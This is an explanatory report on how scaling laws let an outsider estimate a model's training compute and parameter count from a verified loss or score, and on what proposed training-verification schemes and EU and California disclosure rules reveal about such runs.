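# Inferring training compute and model size from verified loss and benchmark values

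## Training runs, scaling laws and verification without disclosure

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers build one by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting, batch after batch, the numbers that determine its predictions. Companies often keep secret how many of these numbers a model has, how much text it was trained on and how much arithmetic the training took, since rivals could use this information to work out what a result cost. Outsiders still estimate these quantities. A model's prediction error and test scores depend on its size and training in a regular way, and published formulas called scaling laws describe that dependence well enough to work backwards from the error or the score to the size of the run.

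Newer work tries to let an auditor check a training run without seeing the model, its data or its code. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scheme, based on a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The auditor first names the quantity to measure, usually the model's prediction error, and a range of acceptable values. The developer then sends a commitment to the model's weights (its learned numbers), a short fingerprint that prevents the developer from swapping them later. After receiving it, the auditor picks the test text. The developer runs the model on that text, reports the resulting value and attaches a proof that the committed weights produce it. The weights and training data stay hidden, but anyone who has the reported value can put it into a scaling law to estimate the model's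 size or training compute.

Such proofs end in a performance figure because proving that every training step took place as declared is very slow. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) put the time to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning at two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving one evaluation of the finished model takes the same time however long the training lasted. Liang and colleagues estimate 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, though they got that figure by adding up the times of operations measured separately on synthetic inputs.

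### Parameters, tokens, loss and scores

A small training run can illustrate all the terms. The model has one billion parameters and is trained on 20.2 billion tokens, the amount Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) recommend for a model of that size in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

A model's size is its number of parameters (N), the numbers learned in training. Counting conventions differ slightly. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) leaves out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues include it. The count is more ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Percy Liang's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) describes a model from the open project Marin with 129 billion parameters in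 total, of which 16 billion are active for any one token.

Training tokens (D) are the pieces of text that the model processes, either whole short words or fragments of longer ones. In the corpus of Kaplan and colleagues, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word, so the example run covers roughly 14 billion words. A token adds to D each time the model processes it. For example, Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, went over its Wikipedia text about 3.4 times.

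The loss (L) measures a model's prediction error on text outside its training set. It is the average, over all tokens in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it is measured in nats. A loss of one nat means that the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/e, about 37%, on (geometric) average. For the example run, the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted gives a final loss of about 2.58 nats, or a probability of roughly 1 in 13. Dividing by 0.693 converts this to 3.72 bits. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 13.2, which is the number of equally likely candidates that would leave the same uncertainty. The zkLLMPoT proof gives the sum over tokens, but the auditor chose the text and can divide by its known length to get the average.

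A loss value is hard to interpret without knowing what text it was measured on. The same model, Chinchilla, had a loss of 0.337 bits per byte on code from GitHub and 1.111 on a set of mathematics problems. Loss also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues expect a change of vocabulary to rescale every loss by a common factor. They found that as models grew, loss on other kinds of text fell in parallel with loss on the kind used in training, with a roughly constant offset. Once someone has measured that offset, loss on text the auditor chooses can still indicate scale.

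A benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, is a cruder measure than loss. On MMLU, an exam-like test in 57 subjects where guessing yields 25%, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, 43.9%. GPT-3 had 175 times as many parameters as the example model and about 15 times as many training tokens. The example model would presumably score near 25%, where a score gives almost no information about the training run.

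### From parameters and tokens to compute

Training compute (C) is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, Kaplan and colleagues reach a simple estimate in three steps.

1. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the product joins a running sum. That makes 2 operations per parameter, or 2N per token.
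2. The backward pass works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the error. It costs about twice as much, 4N, because one set of products carries the error back through the layers and another set turns it into a correction for each weight. The total comes to 6N per token.
3. Every token of training goes through both passes, so the run takes C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For the example run this gives 6 × 10⁹ × 20.2 × 10⁹, or 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the figure Hoffmann and colleagues list. They also checked the rule by counting operations one by one for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. Regulators seem to rely on the rule too. According to PPC Land's *eu clarifies ai model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI include a sample model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained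 on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches 6ND after rounding.

The rule leaves out the computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues drop this term because it is small when the model's internal width is much larger than a twelfth of that length, but it would not be small for narrow models reading long texts. For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters, as Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a database of AI models, notes in its documentation. Using Marin's 129 billion total parameters instead of its 16 billion active ones would overstate compute eightfold.

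Training compute can also be estimated without N or D. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed that large runs attain, typically 30 to 50%. It prefers to count operations when the necessary details are available, because the attained fraction is usually a guess.

### Fitting a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from N and D, or from C alone. To get one, a team trains many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and records the final loss of each. On logarithmic axes the results fall close to a straight line, as they would under a power law, where multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. The team then chooses a formula with a few unknown constants and searches for the values that bring the predicted losses closest to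 the recorded ones.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, established the approach in 2020 with transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, of up to 1.5 billion parameters. When model size was the only limit, loss was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The exponent was −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute. From these fits, they concluded that the best use of ten times the compute was to train a model about five times larger on only about twice the data. Developers followed that advice for two years. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

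Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, overturned the advice in 2022. They trained over 400 models, estimated the best split of compute in three ways, and found each time that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They traced the disagreement largely to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller over time. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for all runs and read off losses partway through. A model stopped partway performs worse than one whose schedule was set for the shorter run, so short training looked less effective than it is, which biased the result towards larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives much the same explanation. In a test of the new rule at 10²¹ FLOP, a 2.8-billion-parameter model beat the 4.74-billion one that Kaplan's law favoured. In a second test, Chinchilla, with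 a quarter of Gopher's parameters, over four times its tokens and about the same compute, scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%.

Their formula is the sum of a term that shrinks with N, a term that shrinks with D, and a constant E, the irreducible loss. The search for its five constants can settle on a locally good answer that is not the best one, so the standard procedure runs the search from each point in a grid of initial guesses (4,500 in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026)) and keeps the best result. That paper's subtitle refers to the Rashomon effect, in which quite different models fit the same data about equally well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that had to reconstruct part of the original data, disputed the confidence intervals that Hoffmann's team reported.

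Scaling laws can still predict well when a team applies one to its own runs. Marin's *About Delphi* reports a forecast of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter run on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and it was within 0.2% of the actual loss. The figure is Marin's own, but the forecast was registered in advance, so the formula could not have been chosen after seeing the result.

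### Pretraining and post-training

All of these laws describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text and every token counts towards the loss. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, changes what the training minimises. Liang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning on instructions usually counts the error only on the response, not the prompt, and that training on people's preferences replaces the prediction loss with a different quantity.

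A developer may well commit the finished, post-trained model to an audit, and that model's loss can differ from its pretraining loss. Liang and colleagues cite results in which adapting a model to biomedical text lowered its loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99 nats but raised its loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. That increase of 0.44 nats is larger than the roughly 0.35 nats that Hoffmann's formula attributes to the example model having only a billion parameters. Someone who mistook 1.63 for the pretraining loss would conclude that the run was far smaller than it was. Fine-tuning compute should also be counted separately from pretraining compute, and Epoch AI records it in its own column.

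### Forward and inverse use

Scaling laws are meant for planning training runs. In this forward use, the developer knows the parameter count N and the number of training tokens D, and predicts the loss L before paying for the run, as Marin did. For one billion parameters and 20.2 billion tokens, Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of 2.58 nats.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer N and D from a loss of 2.58, but a single loss value cannot determine both. By the same formula, a model with two billion parameters trained on about 12.7 billion tokens would also reach 2.58, using around 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP against the example's 1.21 × 10²⁰. The loss does set a lower limit on model size, since a model with fewer than roughly 70 million parameters could not reach 2.58 with any amount of data. Any further fact narrows the range sharply. In the zkLLMPoT protocol, the auditor knows the model's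 architecture and therefore N. For a purely pretrained model, the loss would then give an estimate of D, and so of C, although the protocol discloses neither.

An outsider rarely has the scaling law that fits the hidden model and has to borrow one from public models. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) finds that laws differ between model families, but large transformers are similar enough that a law from one family, plus a single trained model from another, sometimes predicts the second family's performance accurately. The outsider may not have that single model, and even with it the prediction may be inaccurate.

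A verified loss can reveal information about training compute and model size without any break in the cryptography, because a zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the truth of the statement, and the statement contains the loss. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022) illustrates the general problem with average salaries. Secure computation protects the inputs except for whatever can be inferred from the output, so two colleagues who securely compute their average salary can each work out what the other earns. The definition of security also doesn't limit which function they compute. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), ZkAudit lets auditors request the value of an arbitrary function of the committed data and weights, so what such a scheme keeps secret depends on which functions are chosen.

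*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) distinguishes input privacy, which keeps participants in a computation from learning the inputs, from output privacy, which keeps the recipient from reconstructing the inputs from the result. Zero-knowledge proofs provide input privacy, but a recipient can still use a scaling law to estimate training compute or model size from a verified loss or benchmark value. The estimate includes the errors in the scaling law's fit and assumes that the hidden run resembles the public ones.

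## Which numbers inspectors and disclosure rules release

How much an outsider can infer about a training run depends on which numbers are released. Proposals for verifying AI training would release anything from a single "passed" or "failed" to a running count of every operation, and disclosure laws add parameter counts, compute totals and rough data sizes. Most of the technical proposals are still designs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that there is not yet a technical way to check claims about a training run, so regulators rely on developers' own reports.

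### Verdicts

The least revealing output is a yes or no. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for a government to check whether any training run of more than H FLOP, a threshold the parties choose, has broken agreed rules. Firmware on each AI chip logs a hash (a short fingerprint) of the weights in its memory at random moments. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, containing the settings, the sequence of training data and periodic copies of the weights, but gives the inspector only hashes of it.

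The two sides check the transcript on a neutral computing cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the real transcript, and the cluster confirms that it matches the hashes. The cluster reruns short stretches of the training and compares the results with the weights that the chips logged, then outputs "passed" or "failed".

A pass on a plain compute limit H reveals very little about the size of a run. Shavit's method guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H, because a snapshot from the first H FLOP would not prove a violation. If H is 10²⁵, a pass means the run probably used less than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a run a thousand times smaller would pass too. Shavit thinks the gap between H and 2H may not matter much, since scaling laws suggest that loss improves at best logarithmically with compute. He uses scaling laws to judge how harmful a violation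 would be, and doesn't consider that an inspector could use them to work backwards from the outputs.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, also want to release inequalities. In their design (flexHEG), each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure next to a second processor that monitors it. These processors combine their records across many chips and certify, for example, that training a model took less than X FLOP, without giving the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other claims the design could support, such as which data a run used (identified by hashes) or that certain operations did not take place.

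An inequality protects the total only if the inspector can't keep asking about new thresholds. Petrie and colleagues want the devices to be programmable, so that users can verify whatever claims the authorities request. Suppose an authority knows only that a run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and can choose a new threshold after each answer. By halving the remaining range on a logarithmic scale each time, it could find the total to within a factor of about 1.06 after seven answers. If the parties fix one threshold before training starts, the authority gets only one answer and can't narrow the range this way.

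### Logs and accounts

Under Shavit's scheme, the inspector receives much more than the verdict. The developer provides the hashes that its chips logged, matched to the training run each came from, along with a sequence of hashes of the training data points and hashes of the saved weights. The inspector may also need the distances between successive copies of the weights, to decide which parts of the run to check. Shavit nonetheless concludes that the developer has not disclosed "any sensitive information", naming training data, weights and hyperparameters.

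The chip logs alone would allow a decent estimate of compute. In Shavit's worked example, each chip saves snapshots at random times, on average 0.1 per day, so the number of snapshots from a run indicates how many chip-days it took. By his figures, a run the size of GPT-3's would take one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, about 3,640 days at full speed. That would leave about 364 snapshots, a count that varies by chance by only about 5%. Real chips run slower than their peak, so the run would take longer and leave more snapshots. Converting chip time to FLOP requires the fraction of peak speed that the run attained, which Epoch AI puts at 30 to 50% for large runs. The estimate of C would therefore be off by less than a factor of two.

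The data hashes could reveal the token count D. If the developer supplies one hash per data point, the inspector can count the hashes and multiply by the length of a data point, which isn't hard to guess because models usually train on sequences of a standard length. Dividing the training compute C by 6D then gives a rough parameter count N for a dense model. All three quantities would come from material that Shavit's list of protected things does not cover. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid this leak by publishing a single hash of the whole dataset, which doesn't show how many items the dataset contains.

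Other proposals depend on adding up compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did. Inspectors check the registry, partly by re-running some of the declared work in a mutually trusted data centre, and then confirm that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar check among six largely independent layers of verification. Power meters and other sensors estimate the total work a data centre could have done, and the declared work has to add up to that estimate.

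This accounting needs a compute figure for each declared run, or at least for each large one. Whether a person sees that figure depends on the equipment, and Baker and colleagues prefer that developers make their declarations through technology that preserves confidentiality. They define confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, "especially models, data, and code", from unauthorised access and especially theft. A compute total is not a model, data or code, and an inspector who legitimately receives one and divides it by 6D has not stolen anything. A system could therefore meet the definition and still release enough to estimate N.

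Three of their six layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. No protocol fixes in advance what staff disclose in an interview, so the precision of their answers depends on the questions.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a check that would release no figures about a model. Inspectors could limit the network connections of a group of, say, 128 chips so that the group can send out text but can't exchange the updates that training across many groups requires. They could confirm the limit from the physical installation, without access to the code. The check can only rule out large training runs and can't verify anything about a run that the rules permit.

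### A public compute counter

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge scheme for verifying pretraining. Before the run starts, the developer publishes a combined hash of the dataset, the starting weights, and a description of the model and its training step. During training, the chips hash their intermediate results, and a separate device hashes the traffic between machines. The auditor picks steps at random, and the developer proves that those steps followed the description.

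The description stays private, and the auditor sees only its hash. This would improve on earlier work. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), zero-knowledge proofs of training generally do not hide the training process, because the public proof or the program that checks it essentially encodes that process.

For compute limits, the developer commits in advance to public bounds, such as a maximum number of FLOP or training steps. The proof of each training step includes a public count of the FLOP used so far, and the proof fails if the count exceeds the bound. So the auditor learns the running total, and that it is below the limit.

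Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do address what an auditor could infer. They write that the public information gives away only the number of layers and the model's approximate scale, and that regulators already receive both. The counter seems to undermine this, because it gives exact compute figures from which an auditor can work out more:

1. The last counter value gives C for the whole run.
2. The difference between two counter values, divided by the number of steps between them, gives the compute per step.
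3. The developer may also have to make a claim about total tokens, and the same kind of counter works for any quantity that only grows. If the proofs include a running token count, C divided by 6D gives N.

Their reference model, Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By the 6ND rule, that implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. An auditor who had the compute and token totals could use the same rule to recover the 405 billion parameters. An auditor with only the compute total would have to guess how the developer split it between parameters and tokens. Assuming the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend would give 563 billion parameters, about 40% too high.

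Model size could also leak through stored weights and network traffic. The scheme has the developer store a copy of the weights at every step. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 gigabytes, and anyone who learns the size of a copy in bytes can halve it to get N. The traffic between machines grows with the number of layers, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use this to catch a developer who trains a deeper model than declared.

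Their formal privacy claim is only that the auditor learns nothing beyond the public record, which includes the training schedule, run length and proof sizes. This claim may well be true, but it doesn't limit what someone can calculate from that record. Hiding the counter and proving only that it never exceeded the bound would reveal much less. This appears compatible with their design, since they also allow attestations that a quantity is at most some value.

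Nobody can use this scheme yet. It covers only the pretraining of dense models, not mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use, which they say nobody has done for a full language model.

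### Scores and losses

Rules about what a model can do require test results. In Shavit's scheme, once a transcript has passed, the inspector may compute "any functions of the training transcript" that bear on the rules, and he gives the model's performance on specific benchmarks as an example. He doesn't specify whether the inspector sees the score or only whether it breaks a rule. This matters because an outsider can estimate training compute by comparing an exact score with those of public models, while a score known only to be below some limit is consistent with a huge range of training runs.

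Petrie and colleagues favour the limited version. A flexHEG device could certify that a model has not exceeded a given score on a capability test, or that it has exceeded one on a safety test. It could also require regular tests during training and refuse to continue once the model passes a threshold. A halt of this kind would tell the inspector the score at a particular moment, and if the devices were also counting compute, it would tie that score to a value of C. (Several such points from one developer are more informative than one.)

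Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that would run only code both sides have approved and would give neither side access to the other's sensitive data. One reason they give for testing another country's models is to make sure that capabilities are progressing slowly. To check this, inspectors would need to repeat the tests and compare the results over time.

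Zero-knowledge proofs can replace the trusted hardware. Xia and colleagues divide existing proof systems into those that cover a model's outputs, those that cover its training steps and those that certify some property of training. A proof of outputs shows that a committed model gave a particular answer to a question, so proving every answer on a benchmark would prove the model's accuracy on it.

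Proving evaluation results is still slow for large models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a general tool by Tobin South and others that has proved evaluations of models with up to 250,000 parameters. Another system, zkLLM, handles up to 13 billion parameters but takes up to 15 minutes for one pass through the model. At that speed, a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions that each need one pass would take about 250 hours. The result would be accurate to the nearest question, or 0.1 percentage points. A developer could instead prove only that the accuracy is above or below an agreed level.

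The zkLLMPoT scheme releases a loss to an auditor who already knows the architecture. N. Liang and colleagues show that the developer can't claim a loss that the committed weights don't attain. This makes the loss more useful for estimating the size of the training run than a self-reported one, which the developer can round or measure on text that the model predicts well.

The proof can also compare two states of a model, such as before and after further training. The earlier state is then also a hidden input, and the public value describes the change between the two states.

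### What the law asks for

Disclosure laws call for some of the same numbers but don't require proof. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The public can infer that a listed model probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, although the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

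Annex XI of the Act lists the documentation that a developer must keep ready for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. It includes the number of parameters, the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time and the energy consumption. Annex XII lists what developers must tell companies that build products on the model, which includes the number of parameters but not compute. Officials who receive the documentation must keep it confidential.

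The Model Documentation Form in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets how precisely developers report parameter counts and training compute. The AI Office can obtain the parameter count to at least two significant figures and training compute to two. National authorities get the compute only to its order of magnitude. Companies that build on the model get the parameter count as one of eight bands, from below 500 million to above a trillion. Llama 3.1 405B and a model a quarter of its size would both fall in the band for 100 to 500 billion.

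For a dense model whose compute went almost entirely into pretraining, the AI Office can divide C by 6N to get the token count D to within perhaps 10 or 20%, allowing for rounding and the error in the 6ND rule. The office would then know N, D and C quite well without using a scaling law.

The public gets far less information. Under a template that the Commission issued in July 2025, developers must publish a summary of their training data that gives the amount of text as less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000. It includes the small example run from the previous section, with 20.2 billion tokens, and would also include a run almost 500 times as long. The ranges describe the amount of data, so they would not count repeated passes over the same text.

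California's rules require even fewer numbers. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. They must publish reports about their models, but the reports don't have to include total compute or parameter count. Still, a developer subject to the law must have at least started a run above 10²⁶ operations. Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish the number of data points in their training datasets but allows general ranges. A 2023 federal executive order also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it was revoked in 2025.

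### Outputs, recipients and precision

| Output | Source | Recipient | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Shavit; Petrie and colleagues | Inspector | Yes or no for each threshold |
| Verdict | EU list of systemic-risk models | Public | Probably above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute total | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Auditor | Exact count |
| Compute total | Scher and Thiergart; Baker and colleagues | Inspector or trusted device | Chip-hours |
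| Compute total | EU documentation form | AI Office; national authorities | Two significant figures; order of magnitude |
| Parameter count | Liang and colleagues | Auditor | Exact, from the architecture |
| Parameter count | EU documentation form | AI Office; companies building on the model | Two significant figures; eight bands |
| Token count | Shavit | Inspector | Number of data points, from the hashes |
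| Token count | EU training-data summary | Public | Three bands |
| Loss | Liang and colleagues | Auditor | Claimed value, on text the auditor chose |
| Score | Zero-knowledge benchmark proof | Anyone who holds the proof | Nearest question, or above or below a level |
| Series | Petrie and colleagues | Inspector | One verdict for each test during training |
| Series | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Auditor | Compute total at each proved step |

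## Estimating size and compute from a final loss

The run size an auditor infers from a verified loss depends heavily on which published scaling law they use. In the example below, two fits of the same formula to largely the same experiments give compute totals that differ by a factor of more than five.

### The formula and its two fits

The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

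E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text isn't fully predictable. The size term, A/Nᵃ, is the extra loss from having only N parameters. The data term, B/Dᵇ, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, a and b have to be estimated from experiments. In theory, both exponents were expected to be roughly one half, but the fitted values were lower.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | The same, unrounded | Refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* |
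|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI did the refit without the original loss records. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its dot on a published chart, and its loss from the dot's colour. The colour scale had 256 shades, so each recovered loss is accurate to about 0.01. They recovered 245 of more than 400 runs and left out five outliers that had very little training data for their size.

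*Chinchilla Scaling* identifies two faults in the original constants. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a run on 100 billion tokens. The fitting software also stopped searching for the constants too early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, as one of the original lead authors confirmed. The refit implies that training on about 20 tokens per parameter reaches a given loss with the least compute. That agrees with the other two methods Hoffmann's team used and with how they trained Chinchilla, whereas their own constants imply about 70. This agreement is a good reason to prefer the refit, although the refit uses fewer runs and its standard error on B (1,293) is more than half of B.

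### One loss, many models

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With the printed constants, its size term is 0.083 and its data term is 0.163. Adding both to E gives a predicted loss of 1.937.

Suppose that an outsider knows only the 1.937. Subtracting E leaves a reducible loss of 0.247 to divide between the size term and the data term. For any N the outsider cares to try, the steps are:

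1. Calculate the size term, A/Nᵃ.
2. Subtract it from the reducible loss. What remains is the data term.
3. Solve for the token count, D = (B / data term)^(1/b).
4. Calculate the compute, C = 6 × N × D.

Repeating this for many values of N traces out a curve of models that all have the same predicted loss. Here are some points on the curve for a loss of 1.937:

| Parameters | Tokens, printed constants | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens, refit | Compute (FLOP) |
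|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 14.5 trillion | 8.7 × 10²³ | No solution | No solution |
| 30 billion | 2.7 trillion | 4.9 × 10²³ | About 350 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 9.1 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 175 billion | 890 billion | 9.3 × 10²³ | 2.6 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 trillion | 540 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 940 billion | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |

With the printed constants, a model needs at least 2.9 billion parameters to reach a loss of 1.937, however long it trains, and at least 320 billion tokens, whatever its size. Under the refit, the minimums are 23 billion parameters and about 395 billion tokens.

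Between these limits, the compute needed to reach a given loss changes fairly slowly with model size. With the printed constants, every model from roughly 9 to 190 billion parameters reaches a loss of 1.937 with at most twice the minimum compute. A loss therefore constrains C much more tightly than N. An outsider who knows the right law and assumes that the developer used at most twice the minimum compute can still narrow the model's size only to a twentyfold range.

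### The least-compute point

The usual way to get a single answer is to assume that the developer reached the loss as cheaply as possible. Finding that point takes a short argument. Raising N by 1% costs 1% more compute and cuts the size term by about a percent of itself (0.34% with the printed constants). Raising D by 1% costs the same and cuts the data term by b percent of itself. If one of these bought a bigger drop in loss than the other, the developer could save compute by shifting some of the budget towards it. At the cheapest point the two drops are equal:

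a × size term = b × data term

The two terms also have to add up to the reducible loss, R = L − E. So the size term is R × b/(a + b) and the data term is R × a/(a + b). Solving for N and D gives

N = (A(a + b) / (bR))^(1/a)

D = (B(a + b) / (aR))^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues use the same balance in the forward direction, to find the best N and D for a given compute budget.

For a loss of 1.937, the printed constants split the reducible loss into a size term of 0.111 and a data term of 0.135, which correspond to 30 billion parameters, 2.7 trillion tokens and 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The unrounded constants, which differ only by extra decimal places in the exponents and E, give 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 30% less. The refit gives 159 billion parameters, 2.8 trillion tokens and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

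The actual model had 70 billion parameters, so the printed constants give a size 2.3 times too small and the refit gives one 2.3 times too large. The printed constants do better on compute, at 17% too low against 4.6 times too high. But the test is unfair to the refit, because the loss of 1.937 was calculated from the printed constants. The refit predicts a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla, and using that loss with the refit gives 73 billion parameters and 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly right. The two fits disagree about Chinchilla's loss by only 0.037 nats, or 2%, but this becomes a more than fivefold difference in compute when an outsider estimates compute from loss.

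Assuming 20 tokens per parameter, instead of calculating the minimum-compute point, does not resolve the disagreement between the printed constants and the refit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why one ratio can serve for runs of very different sizes. The best ratio changes with compute only to the extent that a and b differ, and they are nearly equal. With the printed constants, the assumption necessarily returns Chinchilla exactly, but with the refit it gives about 150 billion parameters and again 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The ratio determines only how compute is divided between N and D, and the two estimates differ mostly in total compute.

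If the law is right, the least-compute estimate is also a lower bound on compute, because any other split between parameters and data that gives the same loss takes more. A real run can be well above this bound. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The printed constants predict a loss of 1.993 for it, and the model that reaches that loss with the least compute has 16 billion parameters and takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate is therefore too low by a factor of about four for compute and seventeen for size. DeepMind trained Gopher when developers still followed Kaplan's advice, so such a large underestimate is probably less likely today.

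### Why estimates get worse as the loss falls

N at the cheapest point is proportional to R^(−1/a) and D to R^(−1/b), so their product, and with it C, is proportional to R^−(1/a + 1/b). Differentiating gives the sensitivity:

ΔC / C ≈ −(1/a + 1/b) × ΔL / (L − E)

The multiplier 1/a + 1/b is 6.5 with the printed constants and 5.6 with the refit, so a 1% error in the reducible loss causes an error of about 6% in compute, which is tolerable. But the reducible loss is a small and shrinking part of the total. The next table gives the estimates from both fits for a series of losses and how much an error of 0.01 nats changes each estimate, according to the formula.

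| Final loss | Compute, printed constants | Effect of 0.01 nats | Compute, refit | Effect of 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 7% | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 7% |
| 2.00 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 21% | 2.5 × 10²³ | 31% |
| 1.937 | 4.9 × 10²³ | 26% | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 47% |
| 1.85 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 41% | 4 × 10²⁷ | 171% |
| 1.80 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 59% | No solution | No solution |

At a loss of 2.58, which is about that of the billion-parameter example from earlier, the two fits differ by 30%. They differ by a factor of more than two at 2.00 and of about 460 at 1.85. A loss of 1.80 is below the refit's irreducible loss, so no run of any size could reach it, while the printed constants make it an ordinary frontier-scale run of about 10²⁶ FLOP. (By 1.85, the straight-line formula is itself a poor guide for the refit. A drop of 0.01 in the loss there would multiply the estimated compute by nearly eight.)

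With the scaling law's printed constants, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute improvement keeps shrinking. For the small example model, the improvement is 0.26 nats, which is easy to measure. For a model with a loss of 1.937, it is only 0.07 nats. Two frontier runs could differ tenfold in compute and still have losses so close that changing the test text would shift the loss by more than the gap between them.

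E is uncertain too, and an error in E has the same effect as an equal and opposite error in the measured loss. *Chinchilla Scaling* reports a standard error of 0.03 for its E. With the other constants fixed, lowering E by 0.03 would divide the refit's estimate at a loss of 1.937 by 3.5, and raising E by 0.03 would multiply it by five. These factors somewhat overstate the uncertainty, because refitting the law with a different E would shift the other constants to compensate.

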